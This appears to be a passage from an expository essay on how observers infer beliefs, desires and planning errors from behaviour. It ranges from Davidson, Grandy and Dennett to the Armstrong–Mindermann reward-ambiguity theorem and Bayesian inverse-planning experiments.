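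These objections don't affect the point about the gun. Knowing that drawers open is part of having the idea of a drawer, but someone could know many such things and still be wrong about most of what is around her. Descartes imagined a thinker in that position, deceived by a demon. So the argument that error needs a background of true belief is good, but it doesn't show that people are mostly right about their surroundings.

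### Giving people our own mistakes

A rule to interpret speakers so that what they say is true gives bad results if taken literally. In 1973 Richard Grandy described a man called Paul who arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter following the rule would take Paul's remark to be about the man in the garden, because that would make it true. Grandy thought it obvious that Paul means the man in front of him and is mistaken, because we would have made the same mistake in his place.

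Under Grandy's *principle of humanity*, an interpreter should find a pattern of beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar as possible to her own. Davidson's more careful statements come close to this principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his interpreter as imagining herself in the speaker's position and attributing a false belief to him whenever what she knows about his history makes that more reasonable.

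The principle supports the natural conclusion that the woman who missed the toy being moved thinks it is still where it was, since anyone in her position would. It assumes that she resembles the observer, which is different from assuming that she is rational and often easier to defend. Ludwig suggests that we may be able to interpret others because we know they belong to our own species and live in similar conditions. But assuming resemblance is risky when the agent is an elephant that finds food by smell. A person who ignored a stick lying next to out-of-reach fruit would probably have failed to see its use, but the same may not be true of the elephant.

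For animals, Bennett relies on two other constraints. An observer should tie an animal's beliefs to its surroundings and to what it can sense. The observer should also assume that the animal's basic desires stay fairly constant unless its condition changes, as when it has just eaten. If the screaming animal wants to eat eagles, it should show some interest in them on other days. Bennett defends this assumption partly on empirical grounds. An animal whose desires changed quickly and without outward signs would be impossible to explain, but evolution has produced no such animals.

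### Lewis and the economists

In 1974 David Lewis asked whether all the physical facts about a person would settle what he believes, wants and means. He set out several constraints on an answer. The person's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. They should also be the ones he ought to have, given his evidence and upbringing, allowing for mistakes we would have made after a life like his. His words should normally express his beliefs.

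Both explanations of Alice's call meet the first constraint. The second would rule out a desire to kill eagles by screaming, but not the ordinary desire to flatter Bob. Lewis was confident that all the constraints together would leave only one good interpretation. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect interpretations, he wrote, that would show that a constraint was missing. He presented this as a creed, and it is hard to see how anyone could refute it.

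Lewis described decision theory as a systematic statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice, as quoted in Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). On this view, beliefs and desires are, in part, states that give people reasons to act, so Lewis treated people's rationality as neither a discovery nor an optional assumption. Whether a particular creature has any beliefs or desires is still a question of fact.

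Many economists avoid the problem by treating a preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice. On this view, "Alice prefers calling to folding" just means that she calls. Thoma points out that this lets the theory cover habits, careful decisions and even the choices of pigeons without describing what goes on inside anyone. But it leaves open whether Alice wanted to win, and it can't do entirely without belief. Thoma accepts that economists must describe the options to fit what the agent believes about them. If Alice believes she is choosing whether to lose more money to Bob, it is wrong to describe her options as "win the pot" and "give up the pot".

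### Dennett on malfunction

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. If a friend intends to meet you for lunch tomorrow, she will probably be at the restaurant. Ludwig notes that this would be much harder to predict from physics and the state of her body. The same strategy works on a chess computer, because an opponent can expect it to find good moves. The observer assumes that the agent is rational, and successful predictions justify the assumption.

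When predictions from the intentional stance fail, Dennett recommends switching to another stance. If the chess computer overheats and freezes, its opponent should stop explaining the delay by what it believes and wants. She can ask instead how its designers meant it to work, which Dennett calls the *design stance*, or what has happened to its circuits, which he calls the *physical stance*. Both stances can explain the malfunction without attributing beliefs. It is hard to know when to switch, though, because an observer can always keep the intentional stance by attributing a strange enough belief.

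Dennett discussed a smaller breakdown in a 1981 essay. A boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back a dime and a penny, which is 11 cents instead of the 13 he owes. If the customer points this out, the boy will be surprised and hand over two more cents, so he evidently believed he had given the right change. But did he believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents? Dennett thought there might be no answer, because the intentional stance works by finding beliefs that make an action reasonable, and here the boy's reasoning went wrong.

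That seems right for a single slip. The case for a definite false belief would be stronger if the boy short-changed every customer by two cents, as some pupils repeat the same error in subtraction. If we insist on finding a false belief behind each isolated error, we will credit people with many beliefs they never had.

### When several interpretations survive

None of these principles guarantees a single answer. W. V. Quine, Davidson's teacher, argued that "gavagai" could mean "undetached rabbit part" just as well as "rabbit". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, there is a rabbit part wherever there is a rabbit, so a speaker's agreement or disagreement can't show which one the word means. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Davidson was less worried, and compared rival interpretations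 to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

The comparison doesn't fit Alice's case, though it may fit rabbit parts. A friend who wanted to help Alice would do opposite things depending on whether Alice wanted the money or Bob, and would make her worse off by guessing wrong.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann state this problem as a theorem. They assume the observer knows the agent's *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in every possible state. The observer can then predict each action and has nothing more to learn by watching.

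She wants to split the policy π into two parts. The reward function R represents the agent's desires by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's reasoning, including biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π.

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

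*Proof.* Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

The second half of the theorem starts from a planner instead of a reward function. If the planner can produce π at all, some reward function will make it do so. Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial, but the first half means that even an agent's complete policy doesn't rule out any desire.

The example of the woman at the boxes illustrates the fitting pairs. There are two states, with the toy in the first box or the second, and two actions, opening the first box or the second. She did not see the toy being moved, so she opens the first box in both states. The numbers below are the rewards for opening the first and second boxes, in that order.

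| Explanation | Rewards if the toy is in the first box | Rewards if the toy is in the second box | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the toy and thinks it is in the first box | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Does what would be best if the toy were in the first box |
| She wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Opens the first box whatever the rewards |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the highest reward |
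| She wants not to do what she does | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| She wants to avoid the toy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Does what would be worst if the toy were in the first box |

The first row is the intended explanation. The next three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate* pairs, which an observer can build mechanically for any agent. The last row reverses both parts of the intended explanation. The woman wants the opposite of what we thought and is bad at getting it, and the two changes cancel out.

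Watching her in more situations won't remove these rival explanations. Suppose she opens the second box whenever she sees the toy being moved. The observer can then say she likes opening whichever box she last saw the toy in. This reward function only redescribes her behaviour, so it will fit whatever she does next.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Anyone looking at that table will want to appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Surely it is simpler to say that she wants the toy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any fitting pair can be:

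1. Any pair that fits the agent yields her policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does.
3. A degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

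If K is complexity and c a small constant, then for each degenerate pair and every fitting pair (p, R),

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, so its complexity changes by at most a small constant, c. An observer who judges explanations only by their simplicity therefore has little reason to prefer "she wants the toy" to "she wants to avoid it".

Whether there is "little reason" depends on how small c is. A common rule for favouring simplicity halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit in its program. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the intended explanation is about a thousand times as probable as its reverse under this prior. That is enough to choose between those two, but the degenerate pairs may be shorter than both, in which case the same rule favours them over the intended explanation.

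Armstrong and Mindermann think the intended explanation is more complex than its degenerate rivals, because a realistic account of human reasoning needs a lot of detail. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant numbers, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed what they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is only a conjecture, but their conclusion mostly holds without it, since the intended explanation can't be much simpler than its rivals.

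### How costly a wrong guess could be

Suppose a helper acts on its guess about what the woman wants. Its *regret* is the reward that the best possible policy would have earned by her true desires, minus what the helper's own policy earns. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) says that for any policy π the helper might follow,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

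Whatever the helper does, there is some set of desires for which it loses at least half the maximum possible. Suppose it has to open one of two boxes, and the rewards are 1 and −1. The largest possible regret is 2, from taking −1 when 1 was available. A helper that always opens the same box risks the full regret of 2. One that tosses a coin earns 0 on average, so its average regret is 1, half the maximum.

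This is a worst-case statement. If the helper has good reason to think that hardly anyone puts effort into avoiding a toy, its expected loss may be very small. But by Theorem 1, it can't have got that reason from the woman's policy.

### Does the result depend on unfair assumptions?

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the program for the intended explanation is the single character "0". Their argument covers only "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out basic steps such as applying a planner or reversing a reward. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, though nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable. A language built around human psychology might well make the intended explanation the shortest, but choosing that language would itself supply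 the missing assumption.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. One suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, since each degenerate pair puts nearly all its complexity into one of them. But an observer could spread the complexity across both by using one degenerate pair for half the states and a different one for the rest.

Still, people agree quite well about what others want and where they go wrong. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they haven't learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. Agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are true, but people have similar brains and needs, which gives an observer some independent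 support for treating others as roughly like herself. This is the principle of humanity again, and it has much less support when applied to machines or elephants.

The most promising response is to allow only planners that maximise reward given some belief about where the toy is. This rules out planners that ignore reward or seek the lowest reward, but it still leaves Alice's two explanations in another form. The woman who opens the first box may want the toy and think it is there, or she may want to avoid the toy and think it is in the second box. To separate these explanations, the observer also has to assume that beliefs follow evidence. The woman last saw the toy in the first box, so she probably thinks it is there, and opening that box suggests that she wants it.

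Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) had a computer learn an agent's planner from its behaviour, assuming either that the agent was close to optimal or that the computer already knew what the agent wanted in some of the tasks. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the computer could only approximate the planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Other models specify beforehand which errors an agent can make.

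### Measuring beliefs with bets

If an observer could find out what Alice believed about the cards, her call would reveal what she wanted. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose measuring beliefs by offering people bets.

Suppose a woman can bet on the next toss of a fair coin. A correct bet on tails wins her $1 with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins her $1 with probability 0.55. Heads is the better bet, with a 27.5% chance of winning against 22.5%. If she chooses tails, and wants the dollar equally however the coin lands, she must think the probability of tails is above 55%.

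A second procedure measures the belief exactly. The woman names the highest price q, between 0 and 1, at which she would bet on an event, and the experimenter then draws a price r at random. If r is below q, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r should the event happen. Otherwise she wins $1 with probability r should it not happen. If she thinks that the event has probability b, she does better betting on it whenever

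b(1 − r) > (1 − b)r

which simplifies to b > r. Her best choice is therefore to name q = b.

Suppose she names 0.5 for tails before seeing any tosses, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. One explanation is that she likes betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails. Köszegi and Rabin think it far more sensible to say that she commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result is "due" when it hasn't come up for a while. An observer who accepts this can use her mistake to infer her tastes. If after six heads she asks to get blueberries if the coin lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads, and reverses this after six tails, she prefers blueberries, because each time she attaches them to the side she wrongly thinks more likely.

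The method depends on money being worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. This fails for people who already have something at stake in the event. An investor who would be poorer after a market crash would value an extra dollar more in a crash. Suppose she would value it twice as much and thinks a crash has a 40% probability. She then does best to name the price q at which 2 × 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.6 × q, which is about 57%. An observer who took that as her belief would overestimate how likely she thinks a crash is. Another investor might name 57% because she believes it, and the observer couldn't tell the two investors apart from their bets alone.

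Alice also has money at stake on Bob's hand, but a small private bet with a stranger could still help show whether she thinks Bob is ahead. If she bets that he is and then calls, she probably wants to lose. The observer has to assume that a dollar from the stranger matters about equally to her whether or not she wins the pot, and that she isn't using the bet to mislead anyone.

Köszegi and Rabin argue that economists shouldn't object to such assumptions, because their standard theory needs them as well. Suppose a woman always chooses cake over a painful death. She might still prefer the death if someone imposed it on her without giving her a choice. No choice she makes could disprove this, because she would have that preference only when she had no choice. Economists rightly ignore this possibility, but they do so by making an assumption about her preferences, since her behaviour can't rule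 it out.

The bets could also help explain why small investors trade so often that they lose a good deal of money in fees. They may enjoy trading, or they may wrongly think that the shares they buy will do better than others. If they also bet that their new shares will do better, a false belief is the more likely explanation. Köszegi and Rabin had no such betting data.

Even a clear mistake may have more than one source. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who expects, and would choose, to give birth without anaesthetics, but asks for them once labour begins. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have foreseen the pain but lacked the self-control to bear it, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Asking her during labour about a future birth could help to tell which explanation is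 right. She should want anaesthetics next time too if she had underestimated the pain, but may still hope to manage without them if she lacked self-control.

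## How can beliefs, desires and planning errors be inferred together?

Inferring an agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour requires assumptions about how they lead to action. In *inverse planning*, the observer uses these assumptions to describe a range of possible agents, each with its own beliefs, desires and way of choosing. She works out how likely each would be to do what she has just seen, then uses Bayes' rule to judge which one she is probably watching. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand one another's actions. The method lets the observer weigh false belief, bad planning and preference against one another, but it doesn't escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because she still has to exclude strange planners by assumption.

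### From a path to a state of mind

Suppose a man leaves his office for lunch. A noodle shop is to his left and a café is to his right. The observer knows that the noodle shop is closed today. The man turns left.

1. The observer lists the possible agents. She puts a number, or *utility*, on how much the man wants each outcome. Lunch at the café is worth 2 to him. Noodles are worth 4 if he loves them and 0 if he doesn't care for them, and arriving at a closed shop is worth 0. He either thinks the shop is open or knows that it is closed, which makes four possible agents.
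2. She works out what each agent expects from each turn. A man who loves noodles and thinks the shop is open expects 4 from turning left and 2 from turning right. The other three all expect 0 from the left and 2 from the right.
3. She turns these expectations into probabilities. If people always took the best option, only one of the four could have turned left. But people slip, so most models use the *softmax* rule, under which better options are more likely but never certain:

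P(a) = e^(α × EU(a)) / sum of e^(α × EU(a′)) over all available actions a′

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and e is about 2.718. The noise parameter α sets how reliably the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. When α is 0, he chooses at random, and as α grows, he gets closer to always taking that action. When α is 1, the man who loves noodles and thinks the shop is open turns left with probability e^4 / (e^4 + e^2), or about 0.88. Each of the others turns left with probability e^0 / (e^0 + e^2), or about 0.12.

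4. She applies Bayes' rule. If the four agents were equally probable beforehand, she multiplies each probability by a quarter and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

| Possible agent | Probability of turning left | Probability after he turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Loves noodles, thinks the shop is open | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| Loves noodles, knows it is closed | 0.119 | 0.096 |
| Doesn't care for noodles, thinks it is open | 0.119 | 0.096 |
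| Doesn't care for noodles, knows it is closed | 0.119 | 0.096 |

The observer should now be about 81% sure that he loves noodles and 81% sure that he thinks the shop is open, but the two conclusions depend on each other. If she learns that he read the "closed" sign this morning, only the second and fourth agents are left, and they are equally probable. His left turn is then no evidence about whether he loves noodles, and she goes back to being 50% sure that he does.

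For a longer path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices. One left turn is about 7 times as likely from the first agent as from any of the others. Three left turns in a row are about 400 times as likely, because three slips in a row are much less likely than one.

The softmax rule depends only on the product of α and utility, so doubling how much the man wants everything has the same effect as doubling his reliability. A careful man who mildly prefers noodles can behave just like a careless man who loves them. To tell weak desire from carelessness, the observer has to assume either how reliable the man is or how strong his desires are.

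### Lunch from a truck that isn't there

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people draw conclusions like these. Participants watched animations of a student who wants lunch from one of three food trucks, though the campus has only two parking spots. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

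The 16 participants judged that the character in the animation liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. So they inferred that he wanted food from a truck that never appeared, and that he had a false belief about where it was.

The model works like the noodle example, except that the student's beliefs change as he sees more. It treats him as solving a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard description of an agent who acts step by step without seeing the whole situation. Each step carries a small penalty, so a detour suggests that he hoped for something better at the end. Over 73 scenarios, the model's predictions had a correlation with people's average ratings of 0.91 for desire and 0.78 for belief, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

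Simpler models did worse, though not on everything.

| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Weighted score based on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model in which the student knows everything can't represent a false belief, so its failure in the last column is expected. The score based on movement is more troubling because it predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did without representing mental states. Fitting its ten weights to people's answers helped it, but this experiment alone doesn't show that people need to reason about planning to judge beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have acted as the student did in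 them, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret irrational behaviour.

A second experiment, with 176 participants, is better evidence. Participants knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and had to work out where the three carts were. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, the agent sees the cart in the north, goes to look at the one in the west, and returns to the north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly put the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east.

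This inference takes several steps. The agent left the north because he hoped for something better. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to the east to look for the Afghan one. He turned back, so the Afghan cart must have been in the west, and it must have been closed. People used the agent's failure to get his favourite lunch to learn about a place they couldn't see. The full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, against 0.61 for the score based on movement.

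In *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, Tauber and Steyvers (2011) found something similar with a different task. Their 28 students watched one of two shapes move around a small maze and had to say whether it was a cop or a robber. When it moved towards the other shape in plain view, nearly all the answers were "cop". When a wall stood between them, so the moving shape might not have known the other was there, the students were unsure.

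### Giving in to temptation

An agent who follows the softmax rule makes random mistakes, but people often repeat the same mistake. Under a model that treats all errors as random, someone who smokes every day appears to want to smoke, even if she wishes she could quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) therefore presents a model that allows for false beliefs and for a systematic bias called *hyperbolic discounting*.

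An agent with this bias values a reward that is d time steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of what it would be worth now, where k is the strength of the bias. If k is 1 and a step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which she values at only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which she values at $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which she values at $3.23. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

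Evans and colleagues had their agents walk across a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, while a *sophisticated* one does. Suppose both value a doughnut at 6 and a meal at the café at 14, and k is 1. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps away. The other is four steps away, on the direct six-step route to the café.

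At the start, the nearest doughnut counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal as 14/7 = 2, so the naive agent sets off for the café. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, a doughnut counts as 6 and the meal, still two steps away, as only 14/3 ≈ 4.7, so she goes in. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes an eight-step route that avoids the shop. On this route, the meal counts as 14/9 ≈ 1.6 at the start, still more than the nearest doughnut.

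The naive agent's path is hard to explain by her preferences alone. If she had just wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had just wanted the café, she would have walked on. In the model, her path fits only if she chooses very erratically, or if she is naive and slightly prefers the café to doughnuts.

To reach such conclusions, the model compares many possible agents. Each one, written θ, combines a set of utilities, a set of beliefs, a type (naive, sophisticated or free of the bias), a value of k and a noise parameter α. Bayes' rule then gives

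P(θ given the path) ∝ P(the path given θ) × P(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for the sophisticated agent's long detour is that she set out for noodles without knowing it was closed. The model has to infer her preference and her false belief together. If she firmly believes the shop is open, the detour is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot. If she doesn't believe it is open, how much she likes noodles makes no difference to how plausible the path is, as with the man who had read the sign.

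### Do people explain the paths in the same way?

In the first of three experiments, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people either the naive path or the sophisticated one. The participants knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation for the naive path, and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. They were rating a list of four explanations, though, so this doesn't show that they would have thought of temptation on their own.

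In the second experiment, 71 people explained a path in their own words, without being told anything about the agent's knowledge or tastes. They now gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than temptation. One participant suggested that the man who passed the nearer doughnut shop hadn't known it was there. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the path only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. People and the model agreed on the three most likely explanations, but this is a fairly weak test because there were only four to rank.

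In the third experiment, fifty people saw three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café, and judged which place the agent really preferred. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, even though the agent went there only once, because temptation could explain the visits to the doughnut shop. Of the participants, 54% said that the agent preferred the café.

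That is 27 people out of 50, and 50 coin tosses would give at least 27 heads about a third of the time. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points at the 95% level, but the usual formula gives about 14 for a sample of this size, so the true share could plausibly be from 40% to 68%. The two percentages also measure different things. If all 50 people had thought the café was 59% likely to be the favourite and named the likelier option, all 50 would have said the café.

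The result does count against the simple theory that people assume someone likes best whatever she chooses most often. If they did, nearly all participants would have said doughnuts. But an even split could also mean that many participants did not know what she liked best.

### Agents that don't think far enough ahead

Evans and colleagues' agents can be biased or misinformed, but they still plan all the way to the end, which people usually don't do. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that considers a limited number of possible situations, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The model draws the limit at random each time, and medium-length searches are the most common.

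They used the maze game that Alanqary and colleagues later adopted. In one example, an agent that wants the blue gem picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and wastes the key on the first door in front of the blue gem.

After the agent picked up the key, the model still treated all three gems as possible goals. It ruled out the red gem when the agent passed that door. When the agent unlocked the first door, the model inferred that the goal was the blue gem, although that gem was already out of reach.

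A model that treats errors as random noise has trouble with such failures because it assumes that agents plan thoroughly. For an agent that wants the blue gem, wasting the only key on the door is about the worst possible move. Suppose it would unlock the door 1% of the time, and an agent that wants the yellow gem would do so 5% of the time. Unlocking the door is then evidence for the yellow gem, with a likelihood ratio of 5. But an agent that wants the blue gem and doesn't think far ahead may see an open door as progress and unlock it 50% of the time. Compared with the same 5% for yellow, that gives a ratio of 10 in favour of blue. As these invented numbers illustrate, the same failure can support opposite conclusions about what an agent wants, depending on which mistakes the observer thinks it could make.

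In a pilot study with ten paths and only eight participants, the model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.89, against 0.51 for the noise model. In a larger study, Alanqary and colleagues added slips and confused goals to the model and found correlations of 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for a game in which an agent spells words with blocks. In one example from that game, the agent stacks "paer", which people took as a misspelling of "pear". The noise model gave "reap" a higher probability because the agent could reach it from "paer" in fewer moves.

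Modelling mistakes as random noise is often good enough, though. For single false steps in the maze, models with only random errors matched people slightly better than the full model did. The noise model also did well in the word game when the agent needed only one or two moves to undo a bad plan. The full model seems useful mainly when a mistake lasts or can't be undone.

### Reactions to the outcome

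All of these models rely on an agent's actions. People also react to outcomes, and their facial expressions can reveal what their actions don't. Suppose the woman with the toy finally opens the first box and finds it empty.

| What she wants | What she expects | Before she opens it | After she opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy | The toy is inside | Hopeful | Disappointed |
| The toy | The box is empty | Gloomy | Gloomy |
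| An empty box | The toy is inside | Worried | Relieved |
| An empty box | The box is empty | Content | Content |

A person's expression after an outcome shows what she wanted, and a change from her earlier expression shows that her belief was wrong. An observer who sees only the later expression can work out her desire but may have to guess at her belief.

The review *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* expresses this as another use of Bayes' rule. If b is a belief, d a desire, o the outcome and e the emotional reaction, then

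P(b, d given e, o) ∝ P(e given b, d, o) × P(b, d)

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, ran four experiments on whether people can infer what an agent believed and wanted from her emotional reactions. Participants could tell what she had wanted in all four. When she was only a spectator, they were better at telling what she had believed if they saw her react to both the expected and the actual outcome, rather than only to the actual one. When she had caused the outcome herself, seeing both reactions was not enough if her action made little sense given what she believed and wanted. Participants then failed to work out her belief, probably because they adjusted it to make sense of the action, which suggests that a slip could mislead them. A Bayesian model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.95 or higher.

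Facial expressions could also help show why Alice called Bob's bet. If she wins and looks pleased, she probably wanted the money, but if she looks disappointed, she probably wanted to lose to him. This works only if she lets her feelings show, which poker players try not to do. The observer also has to assume that people look pleased when they get what they want.

A reaction can also reveal ignorance of one's own tastes. Someone who has never tried a fruit may choose it, then hate it when she bites into it. She identified the fruit correctly but wrongly expected to like it. In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues told four- and five-year-olds about two puppets who had chosen the same unfamiliar fruit. One said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!". When asked which puppet hadn't known what the fruit tasted like, 12 of 16 children picked the one who disliked it. A second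 group of 16 gave the same result. In another version, one puppet kept eating and the other switched to a different fruit, and 13 of 16 children said the one who switched hadn't known the taste.

Regretting a choice or changing one's mind is therefore some evidence of ignorance. It isn't conclusive, because an agent who gives in to temptation might also regret eating a doughnut, even though she knew exactly what it would taste like.

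Observers can also apply the same reasoning in reverse. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* starts from the beliefs and preferences that observers attribute to a player in a game and predicts which emotions they will expect her to feel about the result. If her actual reaction is very different, they have reason to reconsider what she wanted.

### The cost of considering everything

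An observer who considers beliefs, desires, biases and noise together has to compare many possible agents. If three utilities, two beliefs, a discount rate and a noise parameter can each take just ten values, there are ten million combinations, and she has to work out a plan for each one. Baker and colleagues point out that finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general, and they used approximations even for their small campus.

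Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduced the work by having the observer plan only as far ahead as the agent does. Their program keeps a small set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan. It drops guesses that no longer fit the agent's behaviour and extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. In the maze, which had about 100,000 possible situations, the program took an average of 0.86 seconds per step of the agent's path. The noise model took 154 seconds per step and did no better than picking one of the three gems at random.

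That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the noise model ran out of time before it had solved the maze. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version of the noise model that was given the agent's paths in advance, so it could concentrate on the relevant parts of the maze. After a quarter of the path, this version ranked the right gem first 44% of the time, against 74% for the new program. After three quarters, it did so 80% of the time, against 74% for the program. So in this maze, modelling limited planning gave faster and earlier answers, but not more accurate ones by the end.

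Other researchers simplify the beliefs. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), the agent has separate probabilities for where each object is, instead of one probability for each arrangement of all the objects. Ten objects that could each be in one of five rooms have almost 10 million arrangements but need only 50 separate probabilities. But such an agent can't believe that her keys are wherever her bag is.

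*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) includes the observer's own ignorance in the calculation. She sums the probabilities over all possible states of the world, so she can learn about the agent's goal and beliefs without seeing everything herself. This version of the softmax rule gives higher probability to plans that are estimated to take less effort to complete.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines inverse planning with large language models. It relates inverse planning to *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer infers what an agent finds rewarding by assuming that the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had dropped that assumption because agents that plan badly do not meet it. More recent work includes *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*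 (2026), which applies inverse planning to interactions between people, and *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), on machines that interpret other agents' paths.

### Explanations that are missing from the list

Faster computation doesn't help if the right explanation isn't among those the observer considers. If the man who turned left was going to post a letter, the most probable of the four agents in the table will still be one who loves noodles. The observer can look for signs of this by checking how well the best explanation predicts the behaviour, as well as how it compares with the others. If every agent she considered would have been unlikely to act as he did, she probably needs to consider more explanations.

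The models described here all consider only a few possible explanations for behaviour. Evans and colleagues allow for false beliefs and one bias. The maze has three possible goals and the word game has five. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that considering so few goals is a serious limitation, because people can have any number of goals and often pursue one for the sake of another.

These inferences also depend on prior probabilities. In the noodle example, the observer initially thought the man was equally likely to know or not know that the shop was closed. If she had been 90% sure that he knew, his left turn would have raised the probability that he loves noodles from 50% to only 62%, instead of 81%. Likewise, the 59% in Evans and colleagues' third experiment depends on the prior probability of very erratic behaviour. When they lowered that prior, the inferred probability that the agent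 preferred the café rose.

### Agreement with human judges

Most of these studies measure success by how closely a model matches people's judgements. That is the right test for a theory of how people infer mental states, but it doesn't show that their inferences are correct. The student in the food-truck animations had no real desires, so participants' judgements about them couldn't be checked against a true answer. Baker and colleagues also fitted the noise parameter to people's ratings, so it describes how prone to error people think the student is, which may differ from how prone to error real students are.

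Baker and colleagues suggest that people may judge someone walking towards food quite accurately, because humans probably plan such movements well. In other situations, people may expect others to be more rational than they are, and a model that copied these judgements would copy the mistake. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative to human judgement is a priority for further work.

Even a high correlation between a model's estimates and people's leaves room for disagreement. If the model's estimates were always half as far from 50% as people's, so that it gave 70% when they gave 90%, the correlation would be perfect. But a helper that relied on the model would hesitate in cases where people would be confident enough to act.

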